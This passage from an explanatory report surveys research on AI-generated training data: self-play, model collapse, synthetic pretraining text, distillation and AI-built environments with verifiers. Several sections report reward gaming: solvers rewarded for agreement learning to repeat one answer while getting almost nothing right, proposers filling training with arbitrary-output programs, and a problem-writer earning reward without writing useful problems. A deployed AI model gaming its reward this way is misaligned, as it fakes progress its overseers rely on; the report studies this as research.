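| Qwen2.5-Coder, 3 billion weights | 35.0 | 40.7 | 5.7 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 7 billion | 40.2 | 50.4 | 10.2 |
| Qwen2.5-Coder, 14 billion | 40.1 | 53.3 | 13.2 |
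| Llama 3.1, 8 billion | 16.0 | 19.2 | 3.2 |

The smallest model's performance on tasks like those in training levelled off after about 200 steps, while the 7- and 14-billion-parameter models kept improving. Most of the gain was in mathematics, although the models had practised only on code.

The 7-billion-parameter coding model scored 1.8 points higher than the best comparable model trained on human-curated problems, but the two started from different models. When Zhao and colleagues started from the ordinary version of Qwen2.5 instead, their model scored 46.8. Two other teams that started from the same version scored 46.3 with 8,500 curated mathematics problems and 48.6 with 57,000. At this scale, self-made tasks worked about as well as human-curated ones. The "zero" in the name refers only to this stage of training, since the starting models had already learned from huge amounts of human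 text and code.

Learning to set better tasks contributed little. Training only the solver's role, not the proposer's, lowered the average by 1.4 points. Most of the improvement therefore came from practising on tasks with reliable answers.

The same approach works with other kinds of checker. *Learning to Optimize through Solver-Grounded Self-Play* (2026) uses optimization software as the checker, which finds the best solution to a problem stated mathematically. The model, trained without expert-written data, beat most methods that rely on such data.

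### New abilities or more reliable old ones

A higher score can mean that a model has learned to solve new problems, or that it more often solves problems it could already solve occasionally. To tell these apart, *Towards Understanding Self-play for LLM Reasoning* (Chae, Alam and Rastogi, 2025) compared Absolute Zero models with the models they started from, varying the number of attempts at each problem and counting a problem as solved if any attempt succeeded.

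An invented example shows why this helps. Suppose the starting model solves problems A and B 5 percent of the time each, while the trained model solves A 80 percent of the time and never solves B. With one attempt per problem, the trained model's average success rate is 40 percent, eight times the starting model's 5 percent. With a hundred attempts per problem, the starting model almost always solves both, while the trained model solves only A.

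Chae and colleagues found this pattern in models with 3 and 7 billion weights. The trained models did better than the starting models when given few attempts. With many attempts the starting models did better, although that difference wasn't statistically significant. The safest reading is that self-play made the models more reliable without clearly extending what they could do.

Chae and colleagues also give a formal argument that self-play can't teach a model solutions to which the starting model assigns zero probability. This rules out little in theory, because a language model assigns at least a tiny probability to almost any text. But in practice, a solution that appears once in a billion attempts will never earn a reward.

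AlphaZero improved far beyond the random play it started with, partly because a game between two equally bad players still usually has a winner, so it could learn even from beginners' games. A solver learns nothing from coding tasks it always fails, so the proposer has to find tasks it can solve only some of the time. AlphaZero also trained for 700,000 steps, while these language-model experiments ran for hundreds, too few to show whether much longer self-play would produce new abilities.

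### R-Zero replaces the checker with a vote

Most questions don't come with a program that computes the answer, so *R-Zero* (Huang, Yu and colleagues, 2025) takes the answers from the model itself. Two copies of a model act as Challenger and Solver. The Challenger writes mathematics questions, the Solver answers each one ten times, and the most common answer becomes the label, which training treats as correct.

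If p is the share of answers that agree with the label, the Challenger's reward is

reward = 1 − 2 × |p − ½|

minus a penalty for questions that resemble others in the same batch. The reward is highest when half the answers agree. In each round the Challenger writes 8,000 questions, and the system keeps those on which between three and seven of the ten answers match.

Training a model on the answer that wins a vote among its own attempts can improve it, because correct answers tend to match while mistakes vary. If four of ten answers are correct and the other six are all different, the vote picks the correct answer and training makes it more common. But if five of the ten give the same wrong answer, the vote picks that one and training reinforces the mistake.

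Huang and colleagues measured label accuracy by sampling 200 questions from each of the first three rounds and comparing the labels with GPT-4o's answers. The label figures in the table are for the 4-billion-parameter model, and the other rows show average mathematics benchmark scores for Qwen3 models of three sizes.

| | Before | Round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 | Round 4 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels that were correct | – | 79% | 69% | 63% | – |
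| Score, 0.6 billion weights | 16.8 | 27.4 | 27.2 | 25.1 | 25.2 |
| Score, 1.7 billion | 32.7 | 39.2 | 39.2 | 37.0 | 38.3 |
| Score, 4 billion | 42.6 | 48.1 | 48.4 | 49.1 | 46.5 |

The questions became harder each round, and the vote became less reliable. Some of the measured decline in reliability may come from GPT-4o, which presumably also makes more mistakes on harder questions. The 4-billion-parameter model made most of its gain in the first round, peaked in the third and then dropped, though every model remained well above its starting score.

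It isn't certain that bad labels caused the drop. The 4-billion-parameter model was still improving in round 3, when more than a third of the labels were wrong, and no experiment in the paper repeats the later rounds with corrected labels. Huang and colleagues call the declining accuracy a potential bottleneck.

R-Zero's lack of a checker did no visible harm in the short run. Huang and colleagues also ran Absolute Zero on the 4-billion-parameter model, and it scored about three points lower than R-Zero in mathematics, though R-Zero had the advantage of practising on mathematics directly. R-Zero also depends on questions with short, definite answers, because it has to count how many answers match. Huang and colleagues accept that their method doesn't extend to tasks such as essay writing, where ten responses won't agree word for word.

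Model-generated questions also worked well alongside human data. When the researchers trained the 4-billion-parameter model with R-Zero and then on human-labelled problems, it scored 2.35 points higher than after training on the human-labelled problems alone.

### From games to self-made environments

The rules of a zero-sum game, in which one player's gain is the other's loss, determine exactly who won, so no labels are needed. In *SPIRAL*, Liu, Yu and colleagues (2025) trained language models to play three of these games against themselves: tic-tac-toe, a simple negotiation game, and Kuhn poker, which uses a three-card deck. They then tested the models on eight benchmarks, mostly in mathematics and science.

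After 400 training steps, the average score of a model with 4 billion weights rose from 34.0 to 44.5, and the score of a model with 8 billion weights rose from 39.5 to 49.6. Training the smaller model to imitate 25,000 games played by a stronger model raised its score only to 39.7. Training against a fixed opponent also worked less well than self-play, because the model could learn to exploit patterns in that opponent's play.

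This is transfer from games to other tasks, which seems to be what Narayanan was asking for. But the models were tested on benchmark questions with definite answers, not on open-ended work. Training on Kuhn poker alone was enough to reach 43.4, and a three-card game seems unlikely to teach much mathematics. More likely, the games trained general habits, such as working through cases one at a time, that the models had picked up from text but seldom used. A Llama model that had already been through instruction training gained only 2 points, which fits this explanation.

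The training was also fragile. The player who moves first in tic-tac-toe has an advantage, so Liu and colleagues compared each result with the average result for the same role in the same game. Without this correction, the models stopped writing out their reasoning after about 200 training steps.

Many of the same researchers later had a model design the games as well. In *SPADE* (Liu, Yu and colleagues, 2026), one model writes complete environments as Python programs and then learns to act in them. Each program sets up a situation, responds to the model's actions over several turns and calculates a score. For example, a program might implement a word-guessing game with six tries or a set of office tools for carrying out a customer's request.

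The designer also writes a hint for each environment, and its reward is

reward = score with the hint − score without the hint

If the model scores 0.9 with the hint and 0.4 without it, the designer gets a reward of 0.5. The designer gets no reward for an impossible environment, because the hint doesn't help, or for a trivial one, because the model doesn't need the hint. This formula is better than Absolute Zero's at identifying a task that is currently too hard but learnable, since the hint shows that a solution exists.

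With a 30-billion-parameter model, SPADE scored an average of 5.3 points higher than the best method that used a fixed set of environments, across eight benchmarks not used in training. In separate tool-use experiments, scores rose by 5.7 points on one benchmark and 13.9 on another. Over a run of nearly 400 steps, the environments changed from simple puzzles to longer tasks with several constraints.

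Python can confirm that these programs run, but not that their scores measure anything useful. A game that asks the model to guess a random number, and gives that number as the hint, would earn the designer a high reward and teach the model nothing. The researchers validate environments and guard against such exploits, and the results on outside benchmarks suggest that this worked well enough. Still, Python provides a weaker check here than in Absolute Zero, where it supplies the correct answer.

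SPADE also needed outside material. Liu and colleagues found it critical to base the environments on documents from a large pretraining collection, and to give the designer a memory of the environments it had already made. The documents are mostly human writing that the lab already has, so they cost little to reuse, but the subjects they cover limit the designer's starting points.

### Why self-play collapses

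Several teams have reported runs in which a model's performance improves and then collapses. Researchers have mostly tried to fix this by designing better rewards. In *Survive or Collapse*, Pu, Weng and colleagues (2026) tested whether the reward is the problem by varying it separately from the filter that selects which tasks enter training.

The researchers used a setup much like Absolute Zero's, in which a Qwen3 model with 4 billion parameters had to predict what a Python program would print. The filter admitted a program only if it ran and gave the same output twice, but in some runs they switched the filter off. They also rewarded the solver either for correct answers or, as in R-Zero, for agreeing with its other attempts. To check that the results did not depend on peculiarities of Python, they repeated the experiment in a tiny artificial language in which every program has exactly one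 whole-number result.

| Filter | Solver rewarded for | Accuracy in Python | Accuracy in artificial language |
|---|---|---|---|
| Before training | – | 14% | 53% |
| On | Correct answers | 71% | 61% |
| On | Agreement | 67% | 60–63% |
| Off | Correct answers | under 1% | 50–58% |
| Off | Agreement | under 1% | 18–38% |

Every version learned with the filter on, even when the solver's reward never used the correct answer. Every Python run collapsed without the filter, including those that rewarded only correct answers. The filter is itself a check against the real world, because Python has to run every program, so these results don't show that self-play can work without real feedback.

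Two processes caused the collapses. When the reward was for agreement, the solver learned to give the same answer every time, right or wrong. Within about 200 steps it was earning nearly the maximum reward while getting almost nothing correct. When the reward was for correct answers, the proposer filled the training data with programs whose output depends on chance or on how the computer displays a number. The "correct" answer to such a program is partly arbitrary, so rewarding it teaches the solver nothing. The artificial language has no such programs, which explains why runs using it failed to improve but did not collapse.

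When the solver was rewarded for agreement among its own answers and the filter was off, the collapse happened faster if the proposer had access to correct answers. That proposer wrote cleaner tasks, and the solver's answers to them agreed more easily.

Pu and colleagues also let a fraction of the bad programs through, using agreement as the reward. With 5 percent admitted, the gap between reward and correctness during training rose from 0.16 to 0.44, but test accuracy hardly changed. With 20 percent admitted, test accuracy was still 65 percent, but with 40 percent it was 0.4 percent. Even at 40 percent, the average on a broader mix of tests was slightly above its starting level, so a lab that watched only such an average could miss a collapse in the skill it was training.

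In another run, the researchers kept the filter strict for 150 steps and then let through 5 percent of bad programs. Accuracy at step 500 was 48 percent, compared with 69 percent when the filter stayed strict throughout. A leaky filter never helped in any of the tests, but the 5 percent leak in the earlier test was harmless. That is hard to reconcile with the lower accuracy here, so results may vary a good deal between runs.

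These findings come from one small model and one kind of task. *Recursive Self-Improvement in AI*, a survey of 1,250 papers by Chen, Wang and Qu (2026), describes a study by Lin in which a model's coding ability rose and then collapsed within a single run, even though the model was learning from a genuine test of correctness. An outside check seems necessary for stable training of this kind, but it doesn't guarantee stability.

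### Where the gains level off

Even the stable runs in *Survive or Collapse* stopped improving. The model learned quickly for the first 160 steps, while the proposer was still contributing new problems. It then learned more slowly from stored problems until about step 440, then stagnated. By the end of training, only about 0.7 percent of the proposer's output was entering the training data. Pu and colleagues attribute this mainly to a shortage of problems at the right difficulty, and suggest occasionally adding tasks from outside.

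This is a direct observation of φ, the amount of useful data per unit of compute, falling during training, but within one model of fixed size. The growth models depend on whether φ falls from one generation of AI models to the next, which none of these experiments tests. The closest evidence is that larger models gained more in Absolute Zero and peaked later in R-Zero, which suggests that a stronger model can improve more before it runs out of useful problems.

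Yu, Mou and colleagues (2026), in *Toward LLM Self-Play Under Data Scarcity*, report similar flattening when models train repeatedly on their own answers. By the third round, a model with 1.5 billion weights had improved from 37.1 to 40.3 on mathematics benchmarks, and one with 7 billion had improved from 45.3 to 50.6. Further rounds helped little or made the models worse. The researchers attribute this to accumulated errors in the labels the models produced. The paper is mainly an argument about where research should go, supported by small experiments.

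In another experiment on coverage, Yu and colleagues had several models write 1,000 requests each and estimated how many distinct kinds of request each set contained. Without examples to start from, the two most varied models, DeepSeek-V4 and GPT-5.5, produced the equivalent of about 12 and 11 kinds. When the researchers drew on a full set of 175 existing examples, the figure rose to 29. The figure for the examples themselves was 20, though this comparison is rough because the sets differ in size. A small amount of outside material evidently made the model-written requests much more varied.

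At least one experiment still showed gains after the third round. *MM-Zero* (2026) applies self-play to models that interpret images. An 8-billion-parameter model's average score on visual mathematics rose from 50.7 to 54.1 percent over three rounds, and in an extended run accuracy was still rising at the fifth, though five rounds is still very few. *When Updating Stops Being Learning* (2026) explains that extra rounds eventually stop helping because, once the model has absorbed what its self-made data can teach, further training mostly makes it imitate itself. It also cites work that traces the plateau in long self-play runs to a problem-writer that has learned to earn its reward without writing useful problems.

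The published experiments are mostly in mathematics and code. Yu and colleagues found few studies of self-play on tasks without checkable answers, so there is less evidence that it fails there than that it works elsewhere. Chen and colleagues do report that self-improvement is strongest where the check is strongest, and they rank formal proof-checkers highest and a model's assessment of its own work lowest. Their ranking is a judgment about a literature that dates mostly from 2026, and labs may have better unpublished results.

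The precedent therefore supports a limited version of the single-input picture. When an outside check takes little time and compute, a lab can turn compute into a useful curriculum, at least for a while. Much of AI research has an outside check, since a lab can train a model with a new method and measure the result. But each of these checks takes far more time and compute than running a short Python program. Reed's café owner has to decide whether to stay open for the late train, and the only reliable check is to stay open and see who comes in.

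## Experiments on training with machine-written text

Self-play depends on a program that can check answers. A lab can have a model write another trillion tokens of encyclopedia articles or forum discussions, but most pretraining text like this has no answer to check. For a time, the best-known research on machine-written text suggested that it would gradually ruin models trained on it.

### Model collapse

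Shumailov, Shumaylov and colleagues (2024), in *AI models collapse when trained on recursively generated data*, described how models degrade when each learns from the output of the one before. At first the models lose rare cases. Later their output becomes much less varied and bears little resemblance to the original data. The main cause is sampling. A finite set of generated documents leaves out some rare cases by chance, so the next model can't learn them. Imperfect models and training methods add further errors, which compound over the generations.

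Suppose one human document in 1,000 mentions a rare disease. A model learns every frequency perfectly and writes 1,000 new documents. The chance that none of them mentions the disease is 0.999^1000, or 37 percent. If none does, no later model will learn that the disease exists. Otherwise, the next model learns whatever frequency the new documents happen to have, and the disease may still disappear when that model writes its own documents. The table gives the approximate chance that a topic has vanished.

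| Frequency in human text | After 1 generation | After 5 | After 10 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 in 1,000 | 37% | 73% | 84% |
| 1 in 100 | under 0.01% | 4% | 18% |
| 1 in 10 | almost 0 | almost 0 | almost 0 |

Shumailov and colleagues trained a language model of 125 million weights on Wikipedia articles, had it write a continuation for every passage, and trained the next generation on those continuations. They then repeated the process. They measured perplexity, which is higher when a model is worse at predicting real text. Perplexity was 34 after training on the real articles and rose by 20 to 28 points in later generations. When each generation also saw a random 10 percent of the original articles, performance got only slightly worse.

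This test was harsher than a lab's normal practice because nobody filtered the generated text. The model also wrote it using beam search, which favours typical text because it searches for highly probable wording.

### Adding generated text instead of replacing human text

Gerstgrasser, Schaeffer and colleagues (2024), in *Is Model Collapse Inevitable?*, pointed out that labs don't throw away their old data. They trained sequences of small models, with 9 to 125 million weights, on simple children's stories. Each generation wrote a new collection as large as the original. When the new stories replaced the old ones, the models got worse at predicting the original kind of story. When the new stories joined the old ones, the models stayed as good or improved. (GPT-3.5 and GPT-4 had written the original stories, so this was a test of keeping the original data, not of human writing as such.)

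In a simplified linear model where data accumulates, generation i contributes 1/i of the total, and its random error adds 1/i² to the squared error. The sum 1 + 1/4 + 1/9 + … never exceeds 1.65, however many generations follow. If each generation's data replaces the previous data instead, every generation adds 1. If the old data is discarded but each new dataset is larger than the last, the sum is 1 + 1/2 + 1/3 + …, which grows slowly but without limit.

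Keeping all the earlier data limits the damage but doesn't always prevent it. In a similar experiment on pictures of faces, models trained this way slowly got worse, and details such as glasses disappeared. Keeping everything also requires each generation to train on more data than the last. Kazdan et al. (2025), in *Collapse or Thrive*, fixed the amount of training data while the pool it came from grew, and performance declined gradually. That is closer to a software intelligence explosion, where a lab can't keep enlarging its training runs.

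A later paper, *Strong Model Collapse* (Dohmatob, Feng and colleagues, 2025), analysed a regression problem in which one synthetic example per thousand can be enough to stop larger datasets from improving performance. "Collapse" here means that improvement stops, which can happen at a high level of performance. Similarly, if one in every 1,000 measurements of people's height comes from a ruler that reads 10 centimetres too high, more measurements reduce the random error in the estimated average, but the estimate stays 0.01 centimetres too high. How much this matters depends on how wrong the synthetic data is and on whether the real data is any better. A web page full of advertising and broken sentences may be worse training material than a model's rewritten version of it.

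### Rewriting pages and writing textbooks

In rewriting, also called rephrasing, a model uses the facts in an existing page to write a new version, such as a clear article or a list of questions and answers. In textbook-style generation, the model receives only a topic or an outline and writes mostly from what it has already learned.

In *Demystifying Synthetic Data in LLM Pre-training*, Kang, Ardalani and colleagues (2025) trained more than 1,000 models to compare rewritten web text with textbook-style text. Models trained on one third rewritten and two thirds ordinary web text reached the same accuracy at predicting text 5 to 10 times faster than models trained on web text alone, at least in the larger training runs. Rewritten text alone was no faster than web text, and textbook-style text alone was clearly worse. A mix with one third textbook-style text overtook web text only after about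 20 billion tokens.

*BeyondWeb* (2025), from DatologyAI, a company that sells synthetic training data, reports a similar speed-up. A model with 8 billion weights, trained on 60 percent web text and 40 percent synthetic text, needed 23 billion tokens to match a web-only model trained on 180 billion. Both this comparison and Kang's used web text with little or no filtering, which is easy to improve on. The speed-up was 2.7 times against Nvidia's synthetic data, the strongest alternative in the test.

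*How Can We Synthesize High-Quality Pretraining Data?* (Niklaus, Yamaguchi et al., 2026) tested which kinds of rewriting help by generating over a trillion tokens. Turning pages into mathematics problems, tables, FAQs or tutorials worked better than paraphrasing them. *Generating Pretraining Tokens from Organic Data for Data-Bound Scaling* (Yu and Xiong, 2026) studied the case where a lab has run short of human text. Each model got a tenth of the text that Chinchilla scaling recommends, and the paper compared rewriting that text with repeating it.

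| Study | Model size (weights) | Synthetic share | Result |
|---|---|---|---|
| Kang and colleagues | 100 million to 3 billion | about 30% was best | 5–10 times faster than unfiltered web text |
| *BeyondWeb* | 8 billion | 40% | 7.7 times faster than lightly filtered web text |
| Niklaus and colleagues | 1.2 billion | 60–80% was best | benchmark average of 16.8, against 13.8 for the best web text |
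| Yu and Xiong | 400 million to 2 billion | changed during training | worth 3.4–5.2 times as much fresh text as repetition |

The best shares of machine-written text differ partly because the researchers measured different things. Kang and colleagues tested how well models predict ordinary text, while Niklaus and colleagues used benchmark questions, which they warn resemble the rewritten material. Their models gained most on factual knowledge and reading comprehension, and needed ordinary web text to do well on common sense.

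Studies of one dataset, SYNTH, disagree, which shows how much the choice of test matters. *It's All Training* (2026) describes a model with 600 million weights trained only on SYNTH. It beat two otherwise identical models, trained on Wikipedia and on educational PDFs, by 16 to 17 points on multiple-choice questions, even after those models had received extra training in answering questions. But when Niklaus and colleagues trained a model on SYNTH, it scored 10.0, compared with 13.8 for the best web text. The two comparisons used different web text, tests and amounts of training, so neither shows how well fully synthetic pretraining works in general.

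Variety in machine-written training text seems to matter more than neatness. Niklaus and colleagues examined 1,000 mathematics problems written by each of two small models. Qwen 3 followed the requested format every time, but 115 of its outputs began with identical text. SmolLM2 wrote a complete solution only 68 percent of the time but rarely repeated an opening. Models learned more from SmolLM2's text.

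Yu and Xiong's result bears most directly on a shortage of data. Their largest model had 4 billion tokens of human text to train on. Repeating that text until it stopped helping gave an average score of 54.5 percent, and adding rewritten versions raised it to 58.6. A model trained on 70 billion tokens of fresh human text scored 57.8. The rewriting model was trained to stay faithful to the source and to cover material that the model training on its rewrites hadn't yet learned. This training raised the share of faithful question-and-answer rewrites from 35 to 96 percent.

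So a lab can get much more out of its human text by rewriting it than by repeating it. If rewriting increases the supply fivefold, Chinchilla scaling allows about 25 times as much training compute before data runs short again. But the gains in this experiment ran out after about three rounds of updating the rewriting model. Rewriting might also reduce Davidson's paradigm tax by turning one paper on a new technique into many varied explanations, provided the rewriting model understands the paper well enough to explain it accurately.

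Developers already use rewriting on a large scale. According to the *Arcee Trinity Large Technical Report* (2026), DatologyAI generated more than 8 trillion synthetic tokens for Trinity Large's training data, about 6.5 trillion of them by rewriting web text.

### Learning from a stronger model

In distillation, a student model learns to imitate a teacher, often a stronger one. Epoch AI cites the early example of DistilBERT, which kept 97 percent of its teacher's capability while using 3 percent of the teacher's training compute.

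*The Distillation Game* (2026) describes a more recent test with a 3-billion-weight Llama model. Training on worked solutions from GPT-5.4 mini, Claude Sonnet 4.6 or Gemini 3 Flash raised its score on grade-school mathematics problems from under 1 percent to between 52 and 55 percent. Training on questions and final answers alone raised it to only 3 percent. The low starting score probably reflects trouble with the answer format as well as with mathematics. On a harder set of problems, final answers alone raised the score from 1 to 11 percent, and worked solutions raised it to between 12 and 16 percent.

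These results explain how a lab can catch up with a rival quickly and cheaply, but not how the leading lab could move further ahead, because it has no stronger teacher to copy. *Synthetic bootstrapped pretraining* (2025) cites evidence that a teacher's text can be up to seven times as effective as real data, but that the student's gains soon level off near the teacher's performance. To sustain an intelligence explosion, students would have to surpass their teachers.

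Many of the rewriting experiments have a milder version of this problem. *BeyondWeb* describes a test in which a Llama model continued human documents, and training a student model on the continuations worked as well as training it on the same amount of fresh human text. But the Llama model had learned from far more text than the student's 20 billion tokens, so the continuations may have contained facts from its training data.

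### Can a model add information it lacks?

Information theory seems to rule out improvement without a better teacher. If X is the world, D is the data a model learned from, and Z is anything computed from D alone, then

I(X; Z) ≤ I(X; D)

where I measures how much one thing reveals about another. This is the data processing inequality. Summarising or rewriting D, or thinking about it for a thousand years, can't make it reveal more about the world than it already did.

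The inequality is correct, but it applies only to a closed process. *An Information-Theoretic Criterion for Efficient Data Synthesis* (2026) explains that a verifier, an environment or any other outside signal related to X opens the process. Randomness inside the model doesn't, because it contains no information about the world. Tools can also open the process by giving the model information that wasn't in D, such as how fast a program runs or the contents of a document it has never seen.

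If a lab keeps only the one attempt in 50 that passes a test, the test adds log₂ 50, or about 5.6 bits, of information to each kept solution. That is plenty to pick the right one from a few plausible ideas the model already has, but far too little to supply arbitrary facts. A model that doesn't know a seven-digit telephone number would need about five million guesses on average to find it, and somebody would have to check each one.

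Longer thinking helps for a different reason. The inequality ignores the computation needed to reach a conclusion, so it treats the conclusion as known once the premises are. The rules of arithmetic determine the prime factors of every number, but finding the factors of a large number can take an enormous amount of computation, so a model with limited compute benefits from seeing the answer. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (Finzi, Qiu and colleagues, 2026) proposes a measure of the structure that a learner with limited compute can extract from data, and shows that computation alone can increase it. In one of the paper's examples, AlphaZero, the rules of chess are short, but a network has a great deal to learn from their consequences. Finzi and colleagues caution that their measure doesn't indicate whether the extra structure is useful for any particular task.

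The objection therefore applies to facts that only the outside world can supply, but not to mathematics and much of programming, where a model mostly needs to learn the consequences of known rules. AI research falls in between, because researchers can identify a promising training method by reasoning but need a training run to confirm that it works.

### A model teaching its successor

*Self-Verified Distillation* (2026) tested on a small scale whether a model can improve without a stronger teacher. A Qwen3 model with 4 billion weights generated solutions to coding problems and then trained on them. Its performance on two coding tests got worse when it trained on all the solutions, but improved when it trained only on those that passed its own checks. More attempts and stricter checking generally helped.

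Amin et al. (2025), in *Escaping Collapse*, give a theoretical reason to think weak outside help can be enough. They build on boosting, a technique that combines many barely useful predictors into an accurate one. Their experiments suggest that a lab should use its limited labels on the examples that are hardest for its model.

For rewriting, the generator doesn't have to be stronger than the student either. In experiments by Niklaus and colleagues, a student with 6.2 billion weights scored 16.9 when trained on text from a 1-billion-weight generator and 16.7 when trained on text from a 27-billion-weight one. This is encouraging for a lab that has to use its best model to prepare data for a better one. But a stronger generator may not produce better rewrites, so this way of making data might not improve as AI does.

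A feedback loop would need gains that continue over many generations. Kang and colleagues tested only one round of training on synthetic text, and in the self-training experiments by Yu and colleagues, the gains mostly ended after three rounds. Gerstgrasser and colleagues followed a longer sequence of models, but the models had at most 125 million weights, and the researchers did not select the better stories to train the next generation.

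## Experiments on environments and verifiers built by AI

Machine-written text can help a model learn what people know, but a model needs environments to practise doing a job. Environments are harder to generate than text because their parts have to work together. For example, if a generated web shop has a convincing product page but no working checkout, no model can complete a task that requires buying something.

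### How a model builds an environment

Noronha, Ravikumar and Lin (2026), in *AutoGym*, describe a pipeline developed at Amazon. In one of their examples, a manager at a manufacturer wants to know whether suppliers are delivering on time. The pipeline works as follows:

1. People supply a subject (here, buying industrial materials) and the tools the agent may use. The pipeline chooses settings for the task's structure and difficulty, and a model invents a company and an employee.
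2. The model writes a blueprint of the solution: select the right deliveries, calculate the share that arrived on time, look up the company's target and compare the two.
3. The pipeline builds the world, a database with 800 delivery records and 200 company policies. Some entries are decoys, such as an 85 percent target that applies to a different measure.
4. The model writes the request as a busy manager might. It asks whether the suppliers are "hitting the mark" this quarter, without naming the measure or the target.
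5. The pipeline carries out the blueprint's calculation on the finished database. It finds that 78 of 96 deliveries, or 81.25 percent, were on time, and that the target is 90 percent. The verifier compares an agent's answer with these figures.
6. Another check looks for missing information and for other answers that would be equally defensible. The pipeline repairs faulty parts and discards tasks it can't fix.
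7. Once a model has attempted the tasks, the pipeline makes a type of task easier if the success rate is below 30 percent, and harder if it is above 80 percent.

Building a task this way takes about 16 minutes and costs $2 to $5, while Noronha and colleagues estimate that an expert would charge at least $500.

Raising the difficulty settings produced more tasks that were hard for Claude Opus 4.6, but these mostly replaced medium tasks, which provide the clearest signal when training compares several attempts. At low settings, 10 percent of the tasks were hard, 35 percent were medium and 55 percent were easy. At higher settings, 39 percent were hard, 10 percent were medium and 51 percent were easy.

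### Starting from the solution

If a model writes a question first and then works out the answer itself, its tasks can't be much harder than those it can already solve, and its mistakes end up in the answer key. If it starts from a solution instead, it only has to write a question that the solution answers. Similarly, it is easier to make a maze by drawing the path first and then adding dead ends than by drawing walls and hoping that a path exists.

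Shen, Fan and colleagues (2026), in *Verifiable Hidden Dynamics Play*, start from mathematical problems that ordinary software can solve exactly. Their pipeline draws random numbers for a problem and computes the best possible result. A language model then turns the problem into a working environment, using a real document for the setting. In one environment, the agent manages stocks of three machine parts for six days. It sees a misleading sales forecast and has to query each product to learn the true demand. Its score is

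score = (result − default result) / (best result − default result)

with a minimum of 0 and a maximum of 1. The default result comes from a simple policy that trusts the forecast. Here the default earns 22.74 and the best possible plan earns 45.01, so an agent that earns 33.9 scores about 0.5. No model judges the attempt.

Shen and colleagues trained Qwen3.6-35B-A3B, a model with 35 billion weights, on about 2,200 environments that involved managing stock, routing deliveries or negotiating. They tested it on five kinds of problem, including three it had not been trained on. Its average score rose from 0.20 before training to 0.82 after.

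The untrained model scored 0.96 on the same problems when they were written out in full. Revealing all the hidden numbers at the start of the interactive version raised its score only from 0.20 to 0.23. Training therefore mostly taught the model to act on mathematics it already knew. In one task with a budget of 29 units for seven periods, the untrained model spent 27 in the first three and scored 0, while the trained model planned for all seven and scored 1.

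The researchers also trained a copy of the model on environments from EnvScaler, a pipeline that builds the environment and then has a model write the checks. Both runs used the same training method and number of steps. The table shows results on three outside benchmarks.

| Benchmark | Before training | EnvScaler | Solved problems first |
|---|---|---|---|
| Calling software functions | 61.3 | 58.6 | 64.1 |
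| Planning trips | 0.700 | 0.753 | 0.794 |
| Running online shops for a year (final balance) | 54,294 | 52,661 | 182,844 |

This favours starting from the solution, but the two sets of environments also differ in subject and scoring, so the order of construction may not explain the whole difference. The largest gain needs particular caution because it is an average over five runs, several of the same researchers designed the shop benchmark, and the model had practised managing stock.

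### Broken environments and what repair changes

*Training Needs Trustworthy Worlds* (Zhang, Cheng and colleagues, 2026) measured how often generated environments are broken. The researchers had a language model generate 500 websites in six fields, including banking and healthcare. For each task, they searched for a sequence of actions that would complete it. Only 48.6 percent of the tasks had one.

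The system then looked for faults using fixed rules and four GPT-4 checkers, and repaired the most important faults first. After three rounds, 90.7 percent of the tasks were feasible, and the full method reached 94.8 percent. Checking and repairing took about 18 minutes per website.

Zhang and colleagues trained a very small model, with fewer than 10 million weights, to operate the websites. They then tested it on three outside benchmarks, with these success rates:

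| Training | WebArena (subset) | WebShop | MiniWoB++ |
|---|---|---|---|
| Unrepaired websites | 12.4% | 29.6% | 38.9% |
| Repaired websites, scored at the end | 14.7% | 37.2% | 48.5% |
| Repaired websites, also scored for partial progress | 18.6% | 43.8% | 55.4% |

The first two rows show the effect of repair most directly. Repair added 8 to 10 percentage points on WebShop and MiniWoB++, which most resemble the training websites, but only 2.3 points on WebArena, which is within the margin of error. Scoring partial progress added another 4 to 7 points. The system could score it reliably because it had access to the website's database and could confirm, for example, that the right item was in the basket.

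Zhang and colleagues put individual faults back into repaired websites, trained the model again, and found that some faults did much more damage than others. Content errors, such as placeholder text, were the most common fault in unrepaired websites but often did little harm. Missing buttons and inaccessible forms were rarer but reduced the model's success the most. Such faults can make a task impossible, so the model receives a poor score even for sensible actions and may learn to avoid them.

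AutoGym's results also indicate that some tasks seemed hard only because they were broken. Before repair, 57 percent of its 350 more difficult tasks were hard for Claude Opus 4.6. After repair, 280 tasks remained and 39 percent were hard. The number of hard tasks fell by about 90, though the pipeline had discarded only 70 tasks in total, and the number of easy tasks rose from 105 to about 143. A lab that selected tasks by failure rate alone would therefore have favoured the broken ones.

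### Checking answers with code

Davidson's plan for going beyond human-quality data relies on answers often being easier to check than to find, as with Sudoku. *RESYN* (He, Weir and colleagues, 2026) used the same idea to generate reasoning puzzles. Claude 3.5 Sonnet wrote programs that produce puzzles at five levels of difficulty and check the answers. A filter rejected any kind of puzzle that did not become harder for Claude as the difficulty setting rose, which removed many trivial and impossible puzzles. After filtering, 418 kinds remained.

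The researchers then trained a Qwen2.5 model with 7 billion weights in three ways. They scored its answers with a program that checked them, against answers computed by Claude's code, or against answers Claude had reasoned out in words. They tested the resulting models on Big-Bench Hard, a collection of reasoning tasks, and on its harder successor.

| Source of the training score | Big-Bench Hard | Harder successor |
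|---|---|---|
| Before training | 65.9 | 11.2 |
| Claude's reasoned answers | 68.8 | 14.3 |
| Answers computed by code | 74.9 | 14.2 |
| Code that checks the answer | 75.2 | 14.6 |

Training with verifiers raised the starting model's score on Big-Bench Hard by a relative 14 percent, while training on Claude's reasoned answers raised it by 4 percent. The verifier-trained model therefore scored about 9 percent higher than the one trained on reasoned answers. On the harder benchmark, the three methods roughly tied.

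Computing the answers with code worked almost as well as checking them with code, so the main advantage seems to come from running a program instead of trusting a model's reasoning. The experiment provides less evidence about tasks whose answers can be checked but not computed. Those tasks would matter most once models have to create tasks beyond their own ability.

Part of the gain may also come from better use of skills the model already had. When the prompt included three worked examples, the starting model scored 70.4 and the trained model 73.2, a much smaller gap than without examples.

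### Copying software that already exists

A model can also copy a real application instead of inventing one. In *Safe and Scalable Web Agent Learning via Recreated Websites*, Chae, Park and Ritter (2026) gave screenshots of real websites to a coding agent running on GPT-5.2. The agent wrote a working imitation of each website, including a database, and tested it in a browser. A model then wrote about 50 tasks per website, each with a program to check the result. Web agents could practise on the copies without placing real orders or sending messages to real people.

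Building each website and its tasks took 83.5 minutes and cost $3.60 on average, or about seven cents per task. The method failed on 39 of 136 websites, often because the agent didn't write a working startup script or the system failed to generate tasks. Four graduate students examined a sample of the rest. They found that 90 percent of the tasks were possible but the verifier judged only 76 percent correctly.

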